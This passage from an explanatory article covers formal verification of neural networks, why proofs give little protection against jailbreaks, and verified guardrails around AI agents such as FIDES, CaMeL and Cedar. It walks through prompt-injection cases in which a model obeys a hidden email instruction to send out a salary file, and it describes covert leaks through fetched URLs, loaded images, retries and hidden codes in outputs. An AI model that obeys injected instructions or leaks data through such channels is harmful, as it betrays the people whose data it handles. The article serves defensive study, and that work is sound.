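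The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94 per cent. These were 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks varied greatly in size:

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence and its variations gets the right label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten rules about collision advice | 186 of 186 |
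| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel value | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | The label survives small pixel changes | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label survives small pixel changes | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to anything from one pixel to all of them | 18 of 18 |

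The overall figure depends heavily on the sentence classifiers, which are tiny and supplied almost a third of the problems. The winner solved 91 per cent of the other problems. Although the sentence classifiers had been trained to resist rewording, 662 of their 1,080 boxes contained a point with the wrong label. For the traffic signs, all 36 of the winner's solutions were counterexamples, so it certified no signs.

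The competition doesn't measure how often verification would succeed in ordinary use. The entrants chose the main track by vote, which probably favors problems their tools can handle. But the designers of several image sets removed the pictures that a simple method could verify, so those sets are harder than a random sample.

Certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and a verifier proves stable, is a better measure of what users would get. One team trained image classifiers to be easy to verify and tested each on 10,000 images. On CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, its standard-width network labeled 84 per cent of ordinary images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66 per cent at a radius of 2/255. At 8/255, which is only 3 per cent of the brightness range, the figures for a network of the same design were 57 and 35 per cent. Larger guarantees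 therefore come with much lower ordinary accuracy. Across all six of the team's networks, the verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 5 per cent of the images.

The results matter for security where a network acts as a filter. The winner solved all 150 problems about malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters, and 121 of its solutions were proofs. But these proofs rule out only attacks that make small changes to an existing file, and someone who writes malware can make larger ones.

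### Proofs about real numbers

Most verifiers model a network with exact real-number arithmetic. The network actually runs in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest. On the three-digit machine from the accelerator example, a network that computes 1,000 + 4 − 1,000 gets 0 instead of 4, because the machine rounds 1,004 to 1,000. A verifier could correctly prove that the score is positive in real arithmetic, and the label would still fail on that machine.

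Engineers can guard against this by proving a margin. If they show that the exact score is always at least 0.2 and that rounding never changes it by more than 0.001, the label also holds on the machine. In the two-input network, ordinary 32-bit rounding errors are around a millionth of that margin. In a large network, rounding errors pass through many layers, and operators often store weights with fewer digits to save memory. The order of additions can also change between runs, so the error bound must cover every order that might occur.

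Verifiers also round numbers as they calculate. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, accounts for this when it runs on an ordinary processor, but many tools aren't guaranteed to. Rounding also complicated the competition's scoring. In earlier years, the judges accepted inputs that came within a small tolerance of meeting the specification's conditions for a counterexample, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, the judges used a counterexample against another tool's proof only if it met those conditions exactly when run on a fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this reference software also rounds, so it can't settle cases right at the boundary.

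Users also have to trust the file format. Verifiers read networks in a format called ONNX, which has no formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that its documentation describes convolution, the central operation in image networks, in one sentence, without the mathematics. Two programs could therefore interpret the same file differently.

Ordinary bugs are another risk. The judges marked 94 of NeuralSAT's answers and 58 of nnenum's as incorrect or missing a valid counterexample. Vibecheck had no such answers and came second overall with 3,108 problems solved, although its two developers had an AI coding tool write it over two months. VNN-COMP doesn't require tools to output proofs that a separate checker could confirm, though the organizers call this a long-term goal.

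### From small networks to language models

Language models are transformers, networks that use a step called attention to set how much each part of the input influences every other part. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, which interval methods handle poorly. If *a* lies between −1 and 1, then *a* × *a* lies between 0 and 1, but a verifier that treats the two factors as independent computes a range of −1 to 1. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) reports that such errors accumulate across attention layers until the bounds are too loose to be useful.

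The transformers in the VNN-COMP set show that this work is at an early stage. To make them easier to verify, their designers cut them down to two or three layers and replaced a standard normalization step. They classify about 60 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems, compared with 123 for the winner. This may be a real advance, but the set can't be used to detect false proofs because the designers had removed nearly all images with counterexamples. The judges also marked ten of ACT's answers on other problems as incorrect.

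Researchers have certified parts of larger transformers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares two attention heads in the first layer of BERT-tiny, a small language model. Certificates covering every tiny change to the input didn't distinguish the two heads, but certificates built around sets of five paraphrased sentences did. *BlockCert* (2025) certifies how strongly some components of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, can amplify a change in their input. For the rest of the model, it relies on assumptions and on errors measured on sample inputs, and it claims no guarantee for all possible inputs.

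Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues note in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters. A model with 500 billion parameters would be about 450 times the size of TinyLlama, 3,600 times the size of VGG-16, and more than six million times the size of the largest transformer in the VNN-COMP set. In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa reviewed 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025 and found that scaling to large models was a persistent problem.

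Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that standard verification tools need to fit the weights and the coefficients of the relaxation into one accelerator's memory. They spread this data over several accelerators by adapting methods used to train large models. This makes room for bigger networks but doesn't make the bounds any tighter.

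Text also has no equivalent of a slight change to a pixel. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replacing one token can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A verifier can't try every replacement either, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10^90 ways to fill just 20 positions. The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP avoid this problem because a separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof starts from those. The proof doesn't cover that language model, and a new paraphrase may produce numbers outside the ranges the proof covers.

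Even a certificate for a complete language model would cover only prompts close to a known one, and someone attempting a jailbreak can write an entirely different prompt. A verifier also needs a condition on the model's output scores that it can check, and "harmful" is not such a condition.

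## Why proofs do little against jailbreaks

Proofs do little against jailbreaks mainly because developers lack a formal specification of what they want to prevent, and because attackers can easily reword a request. Developers want to prevent a kind of meaning, whatever words express it. Attackers can send a model any text, but the number of possible prompts is a much smaller obstacle, because some proofs cover more prompts than anyone could test.

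### Nobody has defined "harmful"

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but they have no agreed way to write that rule in logic. *Formal methods + AI*, an article from Galois, a company that specializes in formal methods, notes that machine learning does best at tasks people can't define. It gives the example that nobody can state which relationship between pixel values makes a picture show a stop sign rather than a tree.

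Harm is harder to define than a stop sign, because it depends on who is asking and why, which the system usually can't observe.

One way around this is to let a classifier, a program that sorts text into harmful and harmless, stand in for the definition:

∀ *x* : classifier(answer(*x*)) = harmless

Engineers can meet this specification with a few lines of code that run the classifier on every answer and replace any answer it flags with a fixed refusal. The proof is short and doesn't depend on any facts about the model. But it shows only that no flagged answer gets out, and the classifier may be wrong. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, distinguishes verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"), and this proof provides only verification.

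Even a perfect definition of harm would leave two problems. First, a model that refuses every request satisfies a rule against harmful output, just as a server that never replies satisfies the rule against Heartbleed, so engineers would also have to specify when the model must help. Second, a model normally picks its words at random, weighted by probability. Unless the software removes the unlikely words first, almost any text has a tiny chance of appearing, so a guarantee that harmful text will never appear would be false for nearly every model. Someone would have to choose an acceptable probability of harmful text instead.

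Rules about exact strings avoid these problems. For example, engineers can prove that no answer contains a word from a fixed list of slurs. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls such rules syntactic and rules about meaning semantic. It also describes the extreme case, a system that accepts only approved prompts and returns only approved answers. Engineers could fully verify that system, but it would be little more than a lookup table.

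### A jailbroken model runs correctly

Heartbleed happened because the code lacked a check that the standard required. After a jailbreak, engineers find no such mistake, because the accelerator multiplied the right numbers and the serving software delivered the answer to the right user. Even if every layer from the chip to the access rules were proven correct, the machine would still produce the same harmful answer. The fault lies in the weights, which a programmer can't fix by adding a missing line of code.

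This explains only why a proof about the serving software doesn't help. Verifiers can already prove facts about the weights of small networks, but they need a specification to prove against, so the missing definition is still the obstacle.

Conventional software can also weaken a model's refusals. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) cites research finding that a common way to save memory, storing the model's record of the current conversation with fewer digits, can destroy the effect of safety training without warning. A proof that the serving software computes the same function the developer tested would rule that out. The model would then resist jailbreaks as well as it did in testing, but the proof would not make it more resistant.

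### 10^100 strings and 21 checks

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 different strings of 20 tokens, far too many to test.

Proofs routinely cover larger sets than this. The heartbeat standard allows a payload of up to 16,365 bytes, so about 10^39,411 different payloads are possible. The inequality 3 + *c* ≤ *n* covers them all because the safety of the copy depends on the two lengths, *c* and *n*, and not on the payload's contents. A language model's answer may depend on every token, so engineers have to create some structure before they can prove anything.

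Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, did this for attacks that add text to the end of a harmful request. They start with a filter that labels prompts harmful or safe, and put a procedure called erase-and-check around it:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Remove the last token and run the filter again, and repeat this until *d* tokens are gone.
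3. Reject the prompt if the filter flagged any of these versions.

If the filter flags a request and an attacker appends at most *d* tokens to it, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the procedure must reject the prompt. With *d* set to 20, the procedure runs the filter 21 times, and the proof covers all 10^100 endings of 20 tokens as well as every shorter one. The proof doesn't depend on how the filter works inside, so it applies to a filter of any size.

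Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, as a filter, and found that adding 12 tokens to harmful requests cut its detection rate to zero. With erase-and-check, the certified detection rate equals the filter's rate on unaltered requests. That rate was 100 per cent on 120 harmful requests for DistilBERT, and 92 per cent on 520 for a filter based on the larger Llama 2.

Those two percentages are ordinary test results. The theorem covers only the effect of adding text to a request. The Llama 2 filter missed 8 per cent of the harmful requests even without an attack, and the proof does not help with those. A filter that catches all 120 test requests could also still miss up to about 2.5 per cent of harmful requests, at 95 per cent confidence. That bound applies only to requests like the ones in the test.

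The cost depends on where the attacker may put the extra text. For a prompt that is 100 tokens long when it arrives, the procedure needs this many runs of the filter:

| Where the added text may be | Most tokens added | Runs of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 1,811 |
| Scattered through the prompt | 6 | About 1.27 billion |

In the tests on short prompts, the DistilBERT version took 0.3 seconds to cover one block of up to 30 tokens. Covering scattered tokens took 0.3 seconds for two, 4.6 seconds for four and 28 seconds for six.

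Running the filter more times also makes it more likely to reject a safe prompt. If it wrongly flagged one text in a thousand, independently each time, 21 runs would reject about 2 per cent of safe prompts and 1,811 runs would reject 84 per cent. Real errors are less independent. The DistilBERT filter, which was trained on safe prompts with parts removed, still accepted 98 per cent of safe prompts when it covered blocks of up to 30 tokens. The Llama 2 filter had no such training, and its accuracy fell faster.

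Operators who don't need a guarantee can skip most of the checks. When Kumar and colleagues ran the filter on a random 30 per cent of the shortened versions, it still caught over 90 per cent of the attacks they tried and took under 0.03 seconds per prompt.

### The same request in other words

Erase-and-check works because the original request is still in the prompt, word for word. If the attacker rewords the request, none of the shortened versions matches the one the filter flagged, so the guarantee no longer applies. The filter might flag the new wording too, but nothing proves that it will. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself for future research.

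The distance between two texts doesn't reflect how similar their meanings are. "The guard will now open the gate" and "The guard will not open the gate" differ by one letter but mean opposite things. "How do I reset my password?" and "I'm locked out of my account, what now?" ask for much the same help but have almost no words in common. A certificate with a small radius covers the first pair and misses the second. A radius wide enough to include the second pair also includes a huge number of unrelated sentences, and no single label is right for all of them.

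For images, a small radius at least matches a real limit on the attacker, who may need the altered picture to look normal to people. A jailbreak has no such limit, because the attacker is the user and has no reason to hide the change from anyone. Kumar and colleagues give this as a reason many earlier certificates for text don't carry over to jailbreaks.

Some of those certificates cover replacing any number of words with synonyms from a fixed list. This comes closer to covering all prompts with the same meaning. A 20-word request with five choices for each word has about 95 trillion versions. But attackers can use words that aren't on the list or change the sentence structure.

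Randomised smoothing has a similar problem. SmoothLLM, a defence that adapts it to prompts, makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, runs the model on all of them and follows the majority. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states the full guarantee, which assumes that the attack depends on an added string and that this string always fails once at least *k* of its characters have changed.

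Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested this assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters each, using 500 malicious prompts. The attacks succeeded less often as more characters changed, but the rate didn't drop to zero. On one of their fitted curves it levels off at about 4 per cent, so no value of *k* would satisfy the assumption. They replace it with a weaker one, that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once *k* characters have changed. If *r* is the probability that the model resists on a single altered copy, then

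*r* ≥ (1 − ε) × P(at least *k* of the changed characters fall in the added string)

In one of their examples, a prompt has 240 characters, of which the attacker added 100, and the defence changes 24 at random. They set *k* to 8 and ε to 0.05. The probability that at least 8 of the 24 changes fall in the added string is about 0.86, so *r* is at least 0.82. With ten copies, the model resists the attack on at least half of them 99.6 per cent of the time.

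That figure depends on ε, which comes from measuring known attacks on a particular model. A new attack may have a higher ε, and the authors found that attacks written in fluent language survive more changes than meaningless strings do. The certificate therefore lacks the main advantage of the Heartbleed proof, which covered inputs nobody had thought of. It also assumes that attackers can't adapt to the defence while it runs. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a theoretical analysis of smoothing defences in general and reports that its own two-stage version also works against attacks that adapt to it.

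### Harmless answers that add up

Suppose a company's chatbot is allowed to reveal the total pay of any group of employees but never one person's salary. A user asks for the total for a team of ten and gets $700,000. The user then asks for the total without the team's manager and gets $580,000. Both answers follow the rule, but together they reveal that the manager earns $120,000.

Glukhov and colleagues argue that the same can happen with dangerous information, because people can assemble a harmful whole from parts that are harmless alone. A specification that applies to each answer separately doesn't rule this out. Engineers could write one that covers everything a user has received, but the user may have several accounts or get some of the parts elsewhere.

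In the salary example, engineers can at least define what the answers must not reveal and check combinations of totals by arithmetic. With free text, someone would have to judge the combinations, and even a system limited to 1,000 approved answers has about 167 million combinations of up to three answers.

This objection is weaker than the others in practice. The user has to know which parts to ask for and how to fit them together, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that many users won't. The risk is greatest when the parts are hard to produce but easy to assemble.

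### Can someone always find a jailbreak?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that for a certain class of models, there is always a prompt that brings out the unwanted behavior. They treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Safety training gives the bad part a small weight, but each sentence of a prompt is evidence about which part should continue the text, and can raise that weight again.

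The theorem scores behavior from −1 to +1. It gives a number of sentences that is enough to make the whole model behave as badly as its bad part, to within δ on that scale:

(ln(1/*w*) + ln(1/δ) + ln 4) / β

Here β measures how easily the two parts can be told apart using one sentence of text. If *w* is one in a billion, δ is 0.01 and β is 10, the result is (20.7 + 4.6 + 1.4) / 10, or about 2.7, so three sentences are enough. Better training that makes the bad part a thousand times rarer adds only ln(1,000) / 10, or about 0.7 of a sentence. Generating 1,000 answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds the same amount.

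If a theorem like this applies to a model, the statement "no prompt produces this behavior" is false for that model, and a perfect verifier would return a counterexample. The theorem therefore doesn't expose a weakness in proof tools.

It is less certain that the theorem applies to real models. It assumes that every sentence has a true behavior score, and that the bad part of the model has some weight above zero, stays bad after any prompt, and remains distinguishable from the other part however long the text gets. Nobody can separate a real model into these parts to check. Wolf and colleagues instead fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 2 to behave badly and used it as a substitute for the bad part. The original model's behavior shifted after about three sentences, as the formula predicted. But they tested traits such as disagreeableness, which may be much easier to bring out than dangerous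 technical knowledge.

The theorem leaves several defences open. It doesn't apply if training removes a behaviour completely, though that is hard to confirm. Limiting prompt length could help in principle, but three sentences is already shorter than most useful prompts. The theorem also assumes that the model runs with fixed weights and nothing else steering it, so it doesn't cover methods that adjust the model's internal activity as it answers, or separate filters on its inputs.

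Wolf and colleagues also estimated β for a version of the model without safety training and found that it was about a fifth as large. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behavior rarer but also more distinct, which would make it easier to trigger on purpose.

### The limits of checking the output

Glukhov and colleagues give two arguments that a separate filter can't fully solve the problem either. One concerns models that write code. Rice's theorem shows that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a given way, so no filter can correctly sort all code into malicious and harmless.

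This is less damaging than it sounds. Strictly, the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, as noted in the paper. It also rules out only a method that gives the right answer for every program. The same theorem applies to memory safety, yet engineers still prove that individual programs are memory-safe. A cautious filter could reject any code that comes without a proof that it has the required property. But it would also reject a lot of good code, and someone would still have to define "malicious".

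In their other argument, a user and a model share a code in which ordinary sentences stand for forbidden ones. A filter that has access only to the output, and not to the code, can't distinguish an innocent sentence from a disguised one. Any sentence has a forbidden meaning under some code, so a filter that must block every text that might carry such a meaning for someone has to block everything. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that the filter must permit either every output or none. In the worst case, a filter that permits just two answers still leaks one bit of information each time, much as the verified gateway slows a theft of the weights without stopping it.

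The result assumes that the model can apply any such code without mistakes, which the models of 2023 often couldn't do. More capable models come closer. The result also assumes that the filter sees only the output. A filter that also reads the user's request might find the code there, and the authors say that their strict result doesn't cover this case. It also doesn't cover methods that examine the model's internal activity. So the theorem rules out a perfect output filter, but it doesn't show how many attacks a good one would miss.

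### What developers use instead

Without proofs, developers rely on defences they can measure. Safety training rewards the model for refusing harmful requests, often using people's ratings of its answers. Separate classifiers check the model's prompts and answers. In red-teaming, developers hire people or use other models to look for jailbreaks before attackers do.

In early 2025, Anthropic published one of the clearest measurements of how well classifiers block jailbreaks. It ran 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts against a version of its Claude model, and 86 per cent succeeded. Adding classifiers to screen inputs and outputs reduced that to 4.4 per cent. The classifiers increased the computation needed by about 24 per cent and made the model refuse harmless requests slightly more often. When Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version, four participants got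 through all eight levels within a week.

A success rate of 4.4 per cent is high when anyone can keep trying for free. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 of them would have about an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since a defence that stops one attack tends to stop similar ones. But an average over a fixed set of attempts doesn't show how long a determined attacker would need to succeed.

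The UK's AI Security Institute measures that more directly by recording how long its experts take to break a system. In December 2025 it reported finding universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in every system it had tested. But the time its experts needed for requests about biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

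That is real progress, even though every system still failed. A developer who monitors use may notice seven hours of failed attempts, then close the account or fix the weakness. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the whole problem as security engineers treat others they can't solve completely, by controlling access and monitoring users.

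## Proving limits on the system around a model

Developers can leave a model unverified and prove what the software around it will permit. A model only produces text, so to send an email or open a file, it writes a request that conventional software then carries out or blocks. Engineers can state exact rules for these requests and prove that the software enforces them, even after an attacker has manipulated the model. But the rules prevent only the harms that engineers anticipated, and strict rules also block some useful work.

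### An email assistant under attack

Suppose Alice asks an assistant to summarize today's emails about the budget and send the summary to her manager, Ben. The assistant is a model with tools for reading mail, opening files and sending messages. Every item carries a list of people who may see it, and the software around the model keeps track of who may receive the model's next message:

```
start with allowed = everyone
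when the model reads an item:
    remove from allowed anyone who may not see that item
when the model asks to send a message:
    if every recipient is in allowed, send it
    otherwise refuse
```

One of the emails comes from a stranger and contains a hidden instruction to send the company's salary file to the stranger's address. The model obeys it:

| Step | Who may receive a message afterwards |
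|---|---|
| The model reads Alice's request | Everyone |
| It reads a budget report that only Alice, Ben and Carol may see | Alice, Ben, Carol |
| It reads the stranger's email, which the company treats as public | Alice, Ben, Carol |
| It opens the salary file, which only Alice and Ben may see | Alice, Ben |
| It asks to send the file to the stranger, and the software refuses | Alice, Ben |
| It asks to send the summary to Ben, and the software sends it | Alice, Ben |

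Write read(*i*, *m*) if the model read item *i* before it wrote message *m*, and ⊆ for "are all among". The specification is:

∀ *m*, *i* : sent(*m*) ∧ read(*i*, *m*) → recipients(*m*) ⊆ readers(*i*)

The proof shows that everyone in *allowed* is permitted to see everything the model has read. This is true at the start, when the model has read nothing. It stays true because each time the model reads an item, the software removes from *allowed* anyone who isn't permitted to see it. The software sends messages only to people in *allowed*, so the specification holds. The proof doesn't depend on the prompt or the weights, so it covers attacks nobody has thought of.

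It assumes that the lists of readers are right, that the model remembers nothing from earlier tasks, and that messages can leave only through this code. The last assumption is easy to get wrong. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that can fetch web pages. A hidden instruction makes it request a page from the attacker's site with the user's account number in the address, so the request delivers the number. Even showing the user a reply can leak data if the reply loads an image from the attacker's server. The rule therefore has to cover every tool that communicates outside the system, and verified isolation has to block any other route out.

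The rule would not stop a false summary. If the stranger's email contains an instruction to write that the board has approved the budget, and the model follows it, the software sends the summary to Ben, because Ben may see everything the model has read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in which an email causes the summary to be empty. Engineers could forbid any message whose text depends on untrusted mail, but then the assistant couldn't summarize mail for anyone except Alice.

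The rule also blocks harmless messages. If Alice now asks the assistant to tell Carol the time of a meeting, the software blocks the message because the model has opened a file that Carol isn't allowed to see. Alice would have to start a new session to send it.

### Information-flow tracking

The *allowed* list is a simple form of information-flow tracking, in which software labels data and passes the labels on to whatever a program or model produces from it. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a more flexible version called FIDES. Its labels record who may see an item and whether it came from a trusted source. Before FIDES carries out a request with serious consequences, it checks that no untrusted text influenced the decision to make the request.

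With this check alone, an assistant could do little after reading one stranger's email. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the model that plans the work. For Alice's task, the planning model requests the emails and receives only a name, such as "emails_0". It sends emails_0 to a second model to be summarized, and the result gets the name "summary_0". It then requests that the software send summary_0 to Ben. The stranger's instruction reaches only the second model, which has no tools and so can't open files or send anything.

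Some plans depend on what an email says, for example whether it asks for a meeting. For these, FIDES can restrict the second model to answering yes or no. An attacker may be able to force the wrong answer, but a yes or no can't carry a new instruction.

The guarantee for private data, called explicit secrecy, is that it can't flow directly into anything an outsider may see. Outsiders may still learn something from which tools the assistant uses and when. If an assistant emails a supplier only when the company is short of cash, the supplier learns about the company's finances even if the email contains no private data. Costa and colleagues considered a rule against such leaks too restrictive for practical use.

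The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated workplaces, with attacks hidden in the data. 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary assistant based on GPT-4o, and 21 succeeded against FIDES with its checks off. With the checks on, three attacks succeeded by AgentDojo's criteria. The researchers counted none, because they excluded actions that the checks had actually blocked and actions that their rules permit.

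The test was easier than real use because the researchers labeled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. An operator doesn't know in advance where attackers will hide instructions, and a wrong label can let an attack through without violating the theorem.

The checks also reduced the share of tasks that the assistants completed when nobody was attacking them:

| Assistant, based on GPT-4o | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
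|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Some of the loss came from GPT-4o confusing the names of hidden items. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks, so current models would probably lose less. But a better model wouldn't help with many of the banking tasks, because they tell the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks are meant to prevent.

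### CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. One model turns the user's request into a complete program before anyone's email can influence it. A second model reads the untrusted data and returns values, but can't use tools. An interpreter runs the program, labels each value by its source, and checks the labels before each use of a tool. For Alice's task, the program would fetch the emails, have the second model summarize them, and send the summary to Ben. The stranger's email can change the summary but can't add a step that opens the salary file.

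In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured how much this separation achieves by itself, using 144 pairs of a banking task and an attack from AgentDojo. In 97 pairs, separation was enough because the attack needed a step that the program for the user's task would never contain. In the other 47, the program already included what the attacker needed, such as a payment, so the labels had to stop the attack.

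Researchers who built a rival system tested CaMeL with its label checks on. It blocked every attack, though some of its runs under attack didn't finish, and it completed only 18 of 48 ordinary runs, about half as many as with the checks off. Other systems show similar losses. Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its rules and 8 with them.

CaMeL also had no proof that its labels catch every leak, and Garby and colleagues describe two that they miss. One involves code that doesn't run. The following program is a version of a trick that computer scientists have known since the 1970s:

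```
rich = true
tmp  = true
if balance > threshold:  tmp  = false
if tmp:                  rich = false
if rich:                 email the attacker
```

If the balance is high, the third line changes tmp, and CaMeL labels tmp as private. The fourth line then does nothing, so rich stays true and labeled public, and CaMeL allows the email. If the balance is low, tmp stays true, rich becomes false, and no email goes out. The attacker can therefore tell whether the balance is high, even though CaMeL never sends a value it has labeled private.

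The other leak comes from ordinary Python code around the interpreter, which retries a program after a failure. Each attempt can reveal one bit of a secret through whether the checks block it, and nothing limits the number of retries, so 54 attempts are enough to reveal a 16-digit card number.

Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a language for writing assistants, and proved in Lean that it has no leaks of the first kind. They proved noninterference, which means nothing an outsider sees depends on the secrets, apart from whether the program finishes. The proof covers the interpreter that actually calls the model. An assistant written in LLMbda completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks on, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

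In both attacks, the user asked the assistant to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. To do this task, the assistant has to mark the file as trusted, which LLMbda lets it do explicitly. When the researchers removed this ability, the attack failed, but the assistant also couldn't make genuine payments described in a file. The labels record only where a bill came from, so the assistant can't use them to check whether the user really owes the money.

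### Which leaks to permit

Noninterference is too strict for many assistants. One that answers meeting requests, for example, has to reveal when its user is free. Dongol therefore compares the assistant with an imaginary reference version that has the same plan and rules, but a model that never obeys hidden instructions. The real assistant is "relatively secure" if hidden instructions let an attacker tell apart only secrets that the attacker could also tell apart by sending something to the reference version. An instruction to send the calendar passes this test because a genuine meeting request would reveal the same information, but an instruction to add a password-reset code fails because no meeting request would reveal the code.

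Dongol used Isabelle to prove or refute this property for 25 small example assistants. Hidden instructions gain the attacker nothing if the software withdraws the sending tool before the assistant first reads untrusted text and never gives it back. This result assumes that each hidden instruction triggers a single tool call and that whether the model follows the instruction doesn't depend on the secrets. If the software withdraws the tool just after the assistant reads an email, the model can follow instructions in the email before the tool is withdrawn.

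Asking the user for approval can fail in a similar way. If Alice's approval permits any one message, a hidden instruction can make the model use it first to send private data. If she instead approves the exact text, only that text can go out. Another common defense is to mark untrusted text and tell the model not to obey it. This provides no guarantee, because a proof has to allow for a model that ignores the marking.

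This definition of security has gaps. Suppose an assistant tells anyone whether a guess at a PIN is right. An attacker could tell any two PINs apart by guessing, so the definition also allows a hidden instruction that reveals the whole PIN at once. Dongol defines a stricter version that excludes such cases. The framework also doesn't cover attacks that make the assistant do damage without leaking anything. And software that refuses every request satisfies the definition, so engineers have to test usefulness separately.

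### Access rules in Cedar

Amazon released Cedar, an open-source language for access rules, in 2023. Engineers can use it to control which tools an assistant may use. Two rules cover the case of the salary file:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"assistant", action == Action::"send", resource);
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send", resource)
when { context.private && !resource.approved };
```

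The first rule lets the assistant send messages to any address. The second forbids anyone from sending private data to an address that isn't approved. In Cedar, as in Amazon's authorization engine, the second rule overrides the first.

Amazon's engineers proved in Lean that a formal model of Cedar's engine behaves this way. Customers run a separate engine written in Rust, which the engineers compare with the formal model on large numbers of random requests, so the guarantee for the running code depends partly on testing. In 2024 the engineers reported that the proofs had exposed four bugs and random testing another 21. A solver can also compare two versions of a set of rules and return any request that the new version allows but the old one refused.

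These results concern whether Cedar applies its rules correctly and don't measure how many attacks it stops. Cedar can't determine whether a message contains private data. Other software has to set context.private, and if it sets the value wrongly, the second rule lets the salary file through. Cedar therefore works best with information-flow tracking. How much useful work it blocks depends on the rules and labels engineers give it.

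### Checking answers against written rules

Amazon also sells automated-reasoning checks, which test a model's answers against an organization's written rules. Suppose a company's handbook says that employees qualify for parental leave after 12 months. The check works in four steps:

1. Before the service opens, a language model translates the handbook into logic, here leave → months ≥ 12, and a person reviews the result.
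2. An employee who joined eight months ago asks about leave, and the chatbot says yes.
3. A language model translates the question and answer into months = 8 and leave = true.
4. A solver finds that these values contradict the rule, so the software can block the answer or ask the chatbot to correct it.

The solver's step is as reliable as any other proof, but the translations aren't. If the language model misreads "eight months" as the length of the leave, the solver will reason correctly from a wrong input. When Amazon released the checks in August 2025, it advertised accuracy of "up to 99 per cent". Even at that rate, a service that checked a million answers a day would get 10,000 wrong.

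The checks suit subjects with clear written rules, such as leave or refunds, but are of little use for open-ended questions. They are designed to catch mistakes rather than attacks. If an employee falsely claims to have worked at the company for two years, an answer that correctly applies the rule to that claim will pass. The false budget summary would also pass unless the rules included the board's decision.

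### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposals would extend these proofs from files and messages to an AI system's effects on the physical world. David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), and Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a similar case in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). The approach in the 2024 paper needs a formal model of the world that predicts the effects of the system's actions, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification. Anyone could check the proof before letting the system act.

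Take a driverless truck in a port. In a simple formal model, a truck moving at speed *v* whose brakes slow it at rate *a* stops within a distance of

*v*² / (2*a*)

The specification for a self-driving truck might be that it never hits a stationary obstacle. At 10 meters a second, the truck needs 10 meters to stop if its brakes slow it by 5 meters a second every second. A neural network can drive the truck if a small verified program brakes whenever the gap to an obstacle shrinks to the stopping distance. If we ignore delays, the proof that the truck meets its specification then holds whatever the network does.

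On wet ground, the brakes may work only half as well, so the truck needs 20 meters to stop. It then hits the obstacle, even though the proof is still valid for the formal model.

### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that problems of this kind rule out strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near future. He wrote that proofs apply to symbols, and that people have only rough formal models of the physical world. For example, engineers verified software for NASA's Perseverance rover but proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

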